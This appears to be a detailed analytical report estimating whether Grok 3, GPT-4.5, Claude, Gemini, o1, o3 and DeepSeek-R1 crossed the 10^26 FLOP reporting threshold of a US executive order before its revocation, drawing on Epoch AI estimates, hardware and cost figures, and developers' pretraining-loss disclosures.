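In the three 16-bit cases, Grok 3 crossed the threshold between 25 September and 6 December 2024, and on 24 October in the central case. Training with 8-bit numbers would move each date earlier, to mid-September in the high case. All these dates fall before 20 January 2025, when the order ended.

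This conclusion does not depend on xAI's claim that it finished pretraining in early January. If the run began as late as 28 October and was still going on 20 January, it would have lasted 84 days, and 100,000 H100s would have fallen short of 10^26 FLOP only if their utilisation had averaged less than 14%. Meta achieved 38% to 43% on 16,384 chips for Llama 3.1 405B. A larger cluster is harder to run efficiently, but a drop to a third of Meta's rate would have been a serious failure and hard to reconcile with a tenfold increase over Grok 2.

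The exact day Grok 3 crossed the threshold is much less certain, because xAI has not published a start date for the run and the cluster may have done other work in the same months. The best estimate is October, but it could easily be off by several weeks either way.

### Did any model reach the threshold under the order?

It is easy to conclude from release dates that no model reached the threshold while the order was in force. Epoch AI dates Grok 3, the first model in its dataset above 10^26 FLOP, to February 2025, and the order ended in January. But Epoch AI also points out that its data lag behind events, because a company trains a model some time before announcing it. For Grok 3, the answer depends on which event counts:

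| Event | Date | Was the order in force? |
|---|---|---|
| Training passed 10^26 FLOP | Probably October 2024 | Yes |
| xAI finished pretraining | Early January 2025 | Yes |
| xAI released the model to subscribers | 17 February 2025 | No |
| xAI finished all training | After 19 February 2025 | No |

No model above the threshold was released while the order was in force, but at least one training run crossed it during that time. The order's reporting duty covered ongoing and planned training, so the release date is the wrong date for judging whether the threshold was reached under the order.

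xAI could still have argued that the order's phrase "was trained" did not apply to Grok 3 until post-training was over, when the order was no longer in force. That argument would be weak, because the model had already used more than 10^26 operations by the end of pretraining.

xAI could have known well in advance that Grok 3 would cross. While the model was still only a plan, Musk said that training it would take 100,000 H100s, according to TweakTown's *Elon Musk says training next-gen Grok 3 will require 100,000 NVIDIA H100*. A cluster of that size reaches 10^26 operations in about a month at 40% utilisation, and few companies would build one for a shorter run. If the duty covered planned training, it probably applied to Grok 3 before Colossus was complete. (Colossus also raised a separate question under the order's line for computing clusters.)

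Grok 3 belongs in a count that ends on 31 March 2025, because subscribers to X, Musk's social network, could use it from February. Epoch AI's page on the model gives the release date as 9 April 2025, but that probably refers to the version for software developers, which xAI had promised at launch for "the coming weeks".

### Whether xAI reported the run

There is no public sign that xAI reported Grok 3 to the government. The company did not mention a report in its funding announcement of 23 December 2024, when the order was in force and the run had almost certainly crossed the threshold. It did not mention one in its February 2025 launch post either, although it did refer there to its new framework for managing risks.

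This silence is weak evidence that xAI failed to report, because a company had little reason to advertise that it had complied.

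## GPT-4.5: a model whose estimates fall on both sides

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025, five weeks after the order ended. It was the company's largest model at the time, but OpenAI did not disclose its training compute. Epoch AI's published estimate, inferred from test scores, is 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below the threshold. But Epoch AI has also estimated how many chips OpenAI used and for how long, and those figures imply a total above the threshold. Whether GPT-4.5 crossed it is undetermined, although the evidence leans towards a crossing. If it did, it was probably in the summer of 2024, before Grok 3.

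| Basis of the estimate | Main assumption | Total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Test scores | GPT-4.5 was about as efficient as comparable models | 6.4 × 10^25 |
| Hardware, low | 40,000 H100s for 90 days | 1.2 × 10^26 |
| Hardware, high | 100,000 H100s for 165 days | 5.7 × 10^26 |
| Cost | $200 million at $2 per chip-hour | 1.4 × 10^26 |
| Scale relative to GPT-4 | Ten times GPT-4's compute | 2.1 × 10^26 |

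Only the first total is a published estimate. The others are calculations from published inputs, and the hardware and cost rows assume 40% utilisation with 16-bit numbers.

### The estimate from test scores

Epoch AI estimates GPT-4.5's training compute at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP and labels the estimate low-precision. The method is off by a factor of 2.2 on average, which gives a range of 2.9 × 10^25 to 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP, so an average-sized error could put the model above the 10^26 threshold.

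The validation tests leave it unclear whether the method's estimates for very large models are too high or too low. Its estimate for Llama 3.1 405B was about a third too low when Epoch AI hid only that model, but about a fifth too high when it hid all three Llama 3 models.

Epoch AI's own list also gives some reason to doubt the figure. Its entry for Claude Opus 4, a later Anthropic model, groups GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 as "next-generation" models of possibly comparable scale, but the list's compute estimate for Grok 3 is seven times its estimate for GPT-4.5.

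Epoch AI lists Grok 3 as the first model above 10^26 FLOP. This doesn't show that GPT-4.5 fell below the threshold, because GPT-4.5 came out ten days after Grok 3.

### Why test scores could understate GPT-4.5

Benchmark imputation assumes that a model scores about as well as its peers would with the same training compute. If OpenAI used an enormous amount of compute to train GPT-4.5 and got disappointing scores, the estimate would be that of a medium-sized training run.

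Some observers thought this had happened. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on the model, calls it "a nail in the coffin for scaling laws" and argues that its qualities did not justify its running costs. This criticism only makes sense if GPT-4.5 was much larger than its rivals. Anyone who accepts the imputed figure must believe the model performed about as well as its compute predicted.

Other OpenAI models show that capability scores track compute only loosely. Epoch AI notes that GPT-4.1 performed better than GPT-4.5, but it did not conclude that GPT-4.1 had used more compute and gave no compute estimate for it. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text, but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning after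 pretraining. Post-training also affects the scores of models that are not reasoning models.

The method is also biased towards overestimating newer models, which is why Epoch AI left out Gemini 2.0 Pro. Google released that model in the same month as GPT-4.5, so the estimate of 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4.5 could be too high.

This second bias is probably weaker for GPT-4.5 than its release date suggests. *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Goes Big*, a launch report from DeepLearning.AI, gives the model's knowledge cutoff as October 2023, sixteen months before its release. OpenAI probably trained it in mid-2024, around the same time as some of the models used for comparison.

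### The estimate from hardware

To estimate how much OpenAI spent on training in 2024, Epoch AI used the number of chips and the length of GPT-4.5's training run rather than its estimate of the model's compute. It says it had more evidence about these than about the number of operations. Its 10th to 90th percentile ranges were 40,000 to 100,000 H100s and 90 to 165 days.

The chip numbers come from Microsoft's data centre in Goodyear, Arizona. Epoch AI relied on its own analysis of satellite images and on an estimate by a third party. It did not convert the figures into FLOP, but the hardware formula does so easily. At 40% utilisation, the low ends of both ranges give:

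40,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP

The high ends of the ranges give 5.7 × 10^26 FLOP. Values near the middle, 70,000 chips for 18 weeks, give about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and the run would then fall below the threshold only if utilisation were under 13%.

The low case is much closer to the threshold. It falls short of 10^26 FLOP if utilisation is under 32%, and Epoch AI's normal range for large runs starts at 30%. However, the low case already assumes both a small cluster and a short run, which is less likely than either alone.

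The main weakness of this estimate is that satellite images cannot show which chips were used for which model. OpenAI could have used part of the site for GPT-4.5 and the rest for experiments. A run on 20,000 H100s for 90 days would perform 6.2 × 10^25 operations, almost exactly the estimate based on test scores.

OpenAI's own account makes such a small run less likely. *GPT 4.5* quotes Amin Tootoonchian, the company's chief system architect, as saying in a talk about the model's pretraining that OpenAI "had to go to multicluster training" because no single cluster had enough compute. Meta had trained Llama 3.1 405B on a single cluster of about 24,000 H100s. If OpenAI had needed only 20,000 H100s, it would have had less reason to join clusters together, unless its individual clusters were unusually small.

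Utilisation may well have been below 40%, because GPT-4.5 was trained on a new system at a larger scale. Chips in separate clusters have to exchange results over slower links, and Tootoonchian said that OpenAI could not have trained GPT-4.5 on exactly the same software stack as GPT-4.

The cost figures support the same conclusion as the hardware, but they aren't independent of it. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) uses about $200 million as an illustrative cost of pretraining GPT-4.5. At $2 per chip-hour, this buys 100 million chip-hours, or 1.4 × 10^26 operations. The total would fall below the threshold if the price were above about $2.90, near the top of the $1.50 to $3 range in Epoch AI's spending analysis. In a footnote to the same article, Epoch AI puts the cost of Grok 4 at around $500 million and expects GPT-4.5 to be "in a similar ballpark", though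 slightly lower. That would imply considerably more compute than the $200 million figure does.

OpenAI could have afforded to cross the threshold. Epoch AI estimates that the company spent $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024. A run of 10^26 operations would have cost about $140 million at $2 per chip-hour, less than 3% of that.

### Scale relative to GPT-4, and price

OpenAI presented GPT-4.5 as a step in "scaling unsupervised learning", meaning larger pretraining as opposed to the reasoning training behind o1, but did not say how large the step was. OpenAI has historically increased training compute about a hundredfold with each whole GPT number, a rule its staff also cited in the pretraining talk. By that rule, the half step from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 would imply a tenfold increase. Ten times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 is 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP.

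The actual steps have been a little smaller than the rule implies. GPT-4 used an estimated 67 times as much compute as GPT-3. Half a step of that size is a factor of about eight, which would still put GPT-4.5 at 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP.

The threshold counts only physical operations, which matters more than its exact size. *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, an analysis of GPT-4.5's performance, distinguishes physical compute from "effective compute", which also includes gains in efficiency. To reach the threshold, GPT-4.5 would have had to use 4.8 times as much physical compute as GPT-4. If OpenAI's factor of ten was a target for effective compute, an efficiency gain of just over twofold would have kept the model below the threshold. The analysis assumes that efficiency improves fourfold a year, so a twofold gain takes about six months. More than a year passed between GPT-4's release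 and the probable start of GPT-4.5's training.

*OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Goes Big* instead compared the new model with GPT-4o, saying that OpenAI had used more data and more computation, "possibly 10x more". It based the multiple on OpenAI's general remark that "with every new order of magnitude of compute comes novel capabilities". Epoch AI's spending analysis put GPT-4o at 1 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Ten times that is 1 × 10^26 to 5 × 10^26 FLOP, a range that starts exactly at the threshold. But the remark is weak evidence for a tenfold increase over GPT-4o because OpenAI did not name a baseline model.

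Price is the other public sign of size. OpenAI charged $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens for GPT-4.5. *GPT 4.5* lists GPT-4o at $5 and $15, which makes GPT-4.5 15 times as expensive for input and 10 times for output. The cost of running a model is roughly proportional to its active parameters, so the gap suggests that GPT-4.5 is far larger. If GPT-4o had 100 billion active parameters and GPT-4.5 had ten times as many, GPT-4.5 would have reached 10^26 FLOP after training on about 17 trillion tokens, slightly more than Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B.

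GPT-4.5's price is good evidence that the model was much bigger than GPT-4o, but a poor basis for estimating how many operations its training took. OpenAI may have charged extra to limit demand for a model that used scarce chips, and GPT-4o's parameter count is itself a guess.

The amount of training text is just as uncertain. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*, a summary of the pretraining talk, reports that data had replaced compute as the main constraint on OpenAI's best models. A shortage of good new text could have limited the token count, though OpenAI could have raised it by training on some text more than once.

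### When the training ran

According to Epoch AI's spending analysis, the run "likely began in May, ended in September" of 2024. That length is plausible. In a comment on later OpenAI models, *gw's Shortform* (2026) puts outside estimates of the largest runs at three to four months, within Epoch AI's range of 90 to 165 days.

If the hardware figures are right, GPT-4.5 crossed the threshold between the end of May and early September. A cluster of 100,000 H100s starting on 1 May at 40% utilisation would reach 10^26 operations on 30 May. A cluster of 40,000 starting on 31 May at 30% would reach it on 4 September, but only if the run lasted slightly longer than 90 days. Even the later date is before the earliest plausible crossing date for Grok 3, so xAI's model may have been the second to reach the threshold.

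GPT-4.5 could have crossed the threshold after 20 January 2025 only if the dates are badly wrong. Training on the same 40,000 chips at 30% utilisation would have had to start after mid-October, leaving OpenAI only a few weeks between the crossing and the release to finish pretraining, carry out post-training and test the model. Post-training is also unlikely to have pushed the total over the threshold at the last moment, because in Epoch AI's illustrative figures it cost $2 million, against $200 million for pretraining.

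If GPT-4.5 crossed the threshold, it almost certainly did so while the order was in force. The duty to report could have applied even if the run fell short, because the order also covered planned runs. A company that set out in early 2024 to train a model with ten times GPT-4's compute was planning a run of about 2 × 10^26 operations.

### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers should compare models by perplexity, a measure of how well they predict unseen data. He also released OpenAI's perplexity measurements for 13 of its models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of the company's internal code.

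Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to calculate the loss, or log-perplexity. For each token in the sample, the tester takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, then averages the results. A lower loss is better. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69, and at 60% the loss would be 0.51.

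In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. He names GPT-4.5 as the exception in that period and attributes this to its size. Its loss was close to that of GPT-5.5, which was released in 2026 according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5*.

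This is better evidence of scale than test scores because OpenAI measured the base models, before post-training could affect the result. It supports the view that GPT-4.5's pretraining was much larger than GPT-4o's. GPT-4.5 came close to GPT-5.5 even though GPT-5.5 benefited from later research.

To estimate the number of operations from the loss, outsiders would need a curve relating loss to compute for models built with the same methods and data, but OpenAI published a plot of loss against dates. Raschka wrote that he would still love to see the same plot with training FLOP on the horizontal axis.

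Without that axis, better data can look like more compute. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of data and methods from different years between 2019 and 2025. At 10^19 operations, they found that better data was worth a 12-fold increase in compute and better model design a 3.7-fold increase. They measured performance on simple tests, and the gains may differ at GPT-4.5's scale. But GPT-4.5 needed only 2.6 times GPT-4o's estimated compute to reach the threshold, and a gain from data much smaller than 12-fold could hide a difference of that size or be mistaken for one.

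The choice of test material adds to the problem, because a model trained on more code will predict OpenAI's code better even if its total compute is the same. Mowshowitz also mentions that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the average loss per token can rise without the model getting worse, and the record may not correct for this. The sample was also small, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the graph might be an artefact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

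The record is still a reason to trust the hardware estimate more than the imputed one. But it is a weak measure of compute, so whether GPT-4.5 crossed the threshold remains undetermined. Every total above 10^26 FLOP depends on assumptions about chips, cost or naming that OpenAI has not confirmed, and the only published FLOP estimate is below the threshold.

OpenAI could settle whether GPT-4.5 crossed the threshold by publishing the total operations in its final training run. The chip-hours and average speed per chip, which Meta published for Llama 3.1 405B, would also be enough.

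## Claude and Gemini: two developers that published no compute figures

Neither Anthropic nor Google published the training compute of any Claude or Gemini model released by the end of March 2025. Anthropic has said enough about cost and scale to conclude fairly firmly that its released models were below the threshold on both 20 January and 31 March 2025. Google's released models were also below it on 20 January. Google's status on 31 March is undetermined because it released Gemini 2.0 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro between those dates, and Epoch AI found no sound way to estimate the training compute of either.

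The estimates in this table are all Epoch AI's.

| Model | Developer and date | Estimate (FLOP) | Source of the estimate | Error needed to reach 10^26 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google, December 2023 | 5.0 × 10^25 | Hardware and test scores | 2.0 times | Below |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Google, February 2024 | 1.6 × 10^25 | Test scores | 6.3 times | Below |
| Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic, March 2024 | 1.6 × 10^25 | Test scores | 6.3 times | Below |
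| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic, June 2024 | 3.6 × 10^25 | Test scores | 2.8 times | Below |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | Google, February 2025 | None | None | Unknown | Undetermined |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic, February 2025 | 3.4 × 10^25 | Training cost | 2.9 times | Below |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google, March 2025 | None | None | Unknown | Undetermined |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic, May 2025 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Comparison with other models | Already above | Undetermined, and too late for the count |

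### What the Claude models cost

Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic's largest model of early 2024, is the easiest to place below the threshold. Epoch AI estimated its compute from test scores and considers it similar to GPT-4's. For the model to have crossed the threshold, the estimate would have to be too low by a factor of 6.3, and in Epoch AI's validation test the 90% interval for the error extended only to a factor of 5. Anthropic would also have struggled to pay for such a run. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, the company spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023. A run of 10^26 operations costs about $140 million at $2 per H100-hour, nearly a third of a budget that also had to cover experiments and serving customers.

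An estimate based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's test scores puts its training compute at 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, and its reported cost is consistent with this. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the model cost "a few $10M's to train", as quoted by Epoch AI. At $2 per chip-hour and 40% utilisation, $40 million pays for 2.9 × 10^25 FLOP of 16-bit training, and $80 million pays for 5.8 × 10^25. Training in 8-bit would double both totals. At those prices, the model could have crossed the threshold only if Anthropic had spent close to $80 million and trained in 8-bit.

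Anthropic was more direct about Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, wrote in late February 2025 that the company had contacted him after he published an article and told him that the model "would not be considered a 10^26 FLOP model" and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, "though future models will be much bigger" (quoted in Willison, 2025). TechCrunch's *Anthropic’s latest flagship AI might not have been incredibly costly to train* took this to mean less than 10^26 FLOP. Anthropic had not answered TechCrunch's request to confirm the remark by the time of publication, but the company's later disclosures are consistent with the remark.

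Epoch AI used the cost to estimate a range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP. Its point estimate, 3.4 × 10^25, is close to the geometric mean of the range's endpoints. The top of the range equals the threshold, so the cost alone leaves a small chance that the model crossed it. But Anthropic knew the actual total, and its statement to Mollick removes most of that chance.

### Claude 3.5 Opus and Claude Opus 4

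Anthropic announced a larger model, Claude 3.5 Opus, for 2024 but never released it. Late that year, reports circulated that the company had finished training the model and used it to improve Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of releasing it. Amodei denied the second claim, saying that Claude 3.5 Sonnet's training had not involved "a larger or more expensive model". His denial leaves open whether Claude 3.5 Opus existed and how large it was.

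If the larger Claude 3.5 model existed, it would have needed 2.8 times the estimated compute of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to reach the threshold, which is not an implausible multiple for the larger model in a family. The cost would not have ruled it out either. Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's compute spending has grown about fourfold a year, which would put 2024 spending at roughly $1.7 billion, and a run of 10^26 operations would have taken about 8% of that. However, there is no public evidence that such a run took place. As with Meta's Behemoth, an unreleased model could trigger the reporting duty without adding to the count of released models.

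Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, is the only Claude model above the threshold on Epoch AI's list. Epoch AI based its estimate on comparisons with other Claude models. It estimates that Claude 3.5 Sonnet used 1 × 10^25 to 4 × 10^25 FLOP, and supposes that Claude Sonnet 4 may have been a scaled-up version, at 5.0 × 10^25. Because Opus 4 is larger still, Epoch AI gives it a range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 FLOP, with a point estimate of 1.5 × 10^26, and labels the result "Speculative".

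Taken alone, that estimate would make Opus 4 "probably above", but Anthropic's December 2026 statements suggest the opposite, so the verdict is undetermined. The model came out too late for either count. It would matter to the order only if Anthropic had already planned or started a run of that size by 20 January 2025, four months before the release. That is quite possible, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) shows that the company could have afforded it, with a compute and infrastructure expense of $2.334 billion in the first half of 2025 alone.

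### The disclosures of December 2026

On 4 December 2026, two of Anthropic's co-founders gave the first general statement of how much compute the company uses. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, published Anthropic's record of pretraining loss in reply to the one Pachocki had released for OpenAI. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) says that developers rarely share this kind of data. He also disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10^26 FLOP, according to Faisal's *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026) and Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Kaplan credited algorithmic progress, meaning training methods that get more out of the same number of operations.

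Sam McCandlish made the same statement on the same day and added that outsiders generally overestimate the compute behind Claude. His remarks appear in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. He said some of the models had used considerably less than 10^26. He conceded that publishing this hurt Anthropic competitively, but thought the matter had become too important to keep secret. The disclosure also supported Anthropic's case for a lower regulatory threshold of 10^25. A post on the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), notes a further clarification that the figures include reinforcement learning and other post-training.

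Kaplan's loss record is also evidence about the older models. According to Faisal, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical pretraining losses. ("3.6" is a common name for the October 2024 update of 3.5.) Yet they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal version of an index that combines many capability tests. One would expect nearly equal losses on the same test data if the three shared a pretrained model, or had very similar ones, and post-training accounted for most of the difference in scores. That agrees with Epoch AI's estimates of 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.4 × 10^25 for 3.7, even though Epoch AI based one on test scores and the other on cost.

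Test scores can also mislead about training compute. On the same index, GPT-4.5 scored 137, three points below Claude 3.7 Sonnet, although GPT-4.5 almost certainly had the larger training run. The index results come from different test settings, as Radar Digital points out, so a three-point gap means little. But anyone who inferred compute from these scores would estimate about the same amount for both models.

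Anthropic and OpenAI each measure loss on their own data and in their own units, so the loss curves for Claude and OpenAI's models are comparable in shape but not in value.

### What follows for early 2025

Anthropic's statement is about 2026, but it makes an earlier crossing much less likely. The company spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, nearly four times what it spent in the first half of 2025 and about twenty times what it spent in all of 2023. If most of the models it released with that budget stayed under 10^26 FLOP, it had little reason to exceed that figure in 2024, when it had far less money, for a model that later ones surpassed.

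The inference has gaps. Kaplan and McCandlish said "most", not "all", and neither named a model on either side of the line. Their statement covers only released models, so it would not include an abandoned Claude 3.5 Opus. A developer's compute also doesn't have to rise with every model. Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI's GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, and Anthropic could in principle have trained one very large model early on and smaller ones afterwards. Anthropic's remark to Mollick that future models would be "much bigger" is also a little hard to reconcile with the later disclosure, because a model under the line could be at most about three times bigger than one trained with 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Perhaps Anthropic meant no more than that, or perhaps it meant the minority of models that did cross.

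None of these gaps matters much for the models Anthropic had released by 31 March 2025. Claude 3 Opus is well below the threshold, two kinds of evidence point to the same conclusion for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Anthropic itself ruled out Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If outsiders mostly overestimate Claude's compute, as McCandlish says, the true totals are lower than Epoch AI's estimates.

### How one outsider revised an estimate

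Vladimir Nesov, who publishes compute estimates for leading models on LessWrong, had guessed that Anthropic trained the Opus 4 series with about 3 × 10^26 operations. He revised the guess in a reply to backslashN within a day of the disclosure and listed the assumptions he had changed.

Nesov worked partly backwards from prices. A company's price per token, profit margin and chip efficiency limit how large a model it can afford to serve, so an outsider who assumes very efficient chips will infer a larger model. Nesov then multiplied the model's size by a plausible number of training tokens per parameter. The table shows his assumptions before and after, and the compute totals follow from the standard formula.

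| | Earlier guess | Revised guess |
|---|---|---|
| Utilisation when serving the model | 60% to 70% | About 40% |
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Training tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Number format in training | 8-bit | 16-bit |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 3.0 × 10^26 | 7.3 × 10^25 |
| Hardware | About 50,000 H100s | About 25,000 H100s |

The new compute total is about a quarter of the old one. The smaller model roughly halves it, because fewer parameters also mean fewer tokens at a given ratio of tokens to parameters, and the lower ratio halves it again. The number of chips falls only by half, because chips run at half the speed in 16-bit. He also cut his guess for Anthropic's next large model by a factor of four, for the same reasons.

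Anthropic's statement gave only an upper limit, so Nesov couldn't tell from it which of his assumptions had been wrong. His revised figures are one of several combinations that would fit under 10^26. They also depend on his guess about which models Anthropic meant. He thinks Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.8 were probably below 10^26 and Opus 5.0 possibly was too, while the larger Mythos and Fable models were above it, and Opus 5.5 probably was. If he is right about Opus 4.5 to 4.8, his earlier estimate was at least three times too high, though none of the inputs looked unreasonable at the time.

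His revised figure for the series falls within Epoch AI's range for the first Opus 4 but is only half of Epoch AI's single figure. This is the main reason to doubt that Claude Opus 4 crossed the threshold.

Outside estimates do not all warrant the same discount. McCandlish said that he has no access to other developers' training data and that he believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than they do. The evidence for Grok 3 also differs, because xAI and its supplier said which cluster trained the model and roughly when. The hardware estimate for GPT-4.5 is more prone to this sort of error because it requires a guess about how much of a known site OpenAI used for one run.

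### Gemini 1.0 Ultra and 1.5 Pro

Gemini 1.0 Ultra has the highest compute estimate of any model from before 2025, at 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI combined an estimate based on test scores with one based on what Google had disclosed about the hardware. Google trained the model in several data centres on TPUv4 chips, its own AI processors, but didn't say how many it used or for how long. A TPUv4 performs at most 275 trillion 16-bit operations a second, a little over a quarter of an H100's speed. At 40% utilisation, 50,000 TPUv4s would take about 105 days to perform 5.0 × 10^25 operations. Reaching the 10^26 threshold in that time would have taken 100,000 chips.

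Gemini 1.0 Ultra would be at the threshold if this estimate were too low by a factor of 2.0, and estimates from test scores alone are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Combining test scores with hardware evidence should reduce the error if the two methods' mistakes are unrelated. If each were typically off by a factor of 2.2, their geometric mean would typically be off by about 1.7. The hardware estimate may well be off by more than 2.2, so it is less certain that Gemini 1.0 Ultra falls below the threshold than it is for any Claude model in the count. For GPT-4.5, the hardware, cost and naming all suggest more compute than the test scores do, whereas the estimate for Gemini 1.0 Ultra already includes the hardware evidence.

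The evidence that Gemini 1.5 Pro fell below 10^26 FLOP is much clearer. Epoch AI used the model's test scores to estimate that its training took 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, the same figure as for Claude 3 Opus. The threshold lies outside the method's 90% interval around that estimate.

Epoch AI also lists Google's video generator Veo 2, from December 2024, among models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, but gives no figure for it. It included Veo 2 because people preferred its output to that of Meta's Movie Gen, which had used slightly less than 10^25 FLOP, and because Google had enough chips for a larger run. Neither reason suggests that Veo 2 reached 10^26 FLOP.

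### Gemini 2.0 Pro and 2.5 Pro

Epoch AI gave no compute figure for Gemini 2.0 Pro or Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 2.0 Pro was too new for benchmark imputation, which tends to overestimate compute for later models. Gemini 2.5 Pro is a reasoning model, and Epoch AI does not use the method on reasoning models.

Epoch AI infers only that training Gemini 2.0 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro probably took more than 10^25 FLOP each, a tenth of the reporting threshold. Gemini 2.0 Pro performed at least as well as Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was probably built on a model at least as capable. These comparisons give a rough lower bound on training compute but no upper bound.

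An upward-biased estimate of Gemini 2.0 Pro's training compute could still have been useful. A result far below 10^26 FLOP would have been decent evidence that the model had not crossed the threshold, though a result near or above 10^26 would not have shown whether it had.

Past growth in training compute doesn't show whether Gemini crossed the threshold either. If Google had doubled its training compute every six months after Gemini 1.0 Ultra, it would have reached about 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP by February 2025. But Google's next large model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, apparently used less than a third as much compute as Ultra, and Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI also fell behind the trend in 2024.

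Google certainly had enough chips. In December 2024 it introduced Gemini 2.0 and announced clusters of 100,000 Trillium chips, a newer TPU nearly as fast as an H100. At 40% utilisation, one such cluster would reach 10^26 operations in about a month. A year later the company's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, had the equivalent of roughly 1 million to 2.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI chip users explorer* (2026). Even the lower number would reach the threshold in three days.

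Capacity on this scale is little help in estimating the compute used for any single model. Epoch AI's range for Google DeepMind is so wide because Google divides its chips between its laboratory, its cloud customers and its other AI products, and outsiders don't know how much each gets. Epoch AI could at least link GPT-4.5's training run to a site and a period. No comparable evidence shows how many chips Google used to train Gemini 2.0 Pro or 2.5 Pro, or for how long, so the evidence doesn't indicate whether either model crossed the threshold.

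If Gemini 2.0 Pro crossed the threshold, it almost certainly did so while the order was in force. Google released it on 5 February 2025, sixteen days after the revocation, and had let users try experimental versions of Gemini 2.0 since December. The timing is less clear for Gemini 2.5 Pro, because Google released it on 25 March, nine weeks after the revocation, and has not said when its training began.

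## o1, o3 and DeepSeek-R1: strong reasoning models and what counts as training compute

DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and coding, used at most about 4% of the 10^26 FLOP threshold, so it was below the threshold however training compute is counted. OpenAI has not published the training compute of o1 or its successor, o3, so it is unknown whether either model crossed the threshold, though the evidence leans towards both being below it.

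All three models outperform earlier models mainly because they were trained with reinforcement learning and reason for longer when used. None is known to have needed a larger pretraining run. For these models, it also matters that the order never specified which kinds of computing count as training.

| Model | Developer and date | Estimate (FLOP) | Basis | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | OpenAI, preview September 2024, full version December 2024 | 3.9 × 10^25 to 4.6 × 10^25 | Assumes GPT-4o as the base model | Undetermined |
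| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek, December 2024 | 3.3 × 10^24 | Published parameters and tokens | Below |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek, January 2025 | At most 3.9 × 10^24 | DeepSeek-V3 plus reinforcement learning | Below |
| o3 | OpenAI, announced December 2024, released April 2025 | 4.4 × 10^25 to 1.1 × 10^26 | Assumes GPT-4o as the base model | Undetermined, and too late for the count |

### How the models gained their ability

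OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that o1, which writes out its intermediate steps before it answers, became more accurate both with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics exam for high-school students, GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems and o1 solved 74%. Taking the most common answer from 64 attempts raised o1's score to 83%, which required more computing per question but no further training.

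OpenAI did not publish its training method, but DeepSeek did. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes an experimental version, R1-Zero, which the company trained directly from DeepSeek-V3's pretrained model. The model wrote 16 answers to each problem, and a program checked them, for example by comparing a final number with the known solution or by running code against tests. The training algorithm then compared each answer's score with the average for the 16 and adjusted the parameters to make the better answers more likely.

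R1-Zero's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during this training. Its answers also grew longer, although DeepSeek had not taught it to reason at length. For R1, DeepSeek added worked examples and further reinforcement learning, partly because R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages.

### DeepSeek-V3 and R1

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives both numbers needed for the standard formula. The model has 671 billion parameters, but only 37 billion are active for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

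6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

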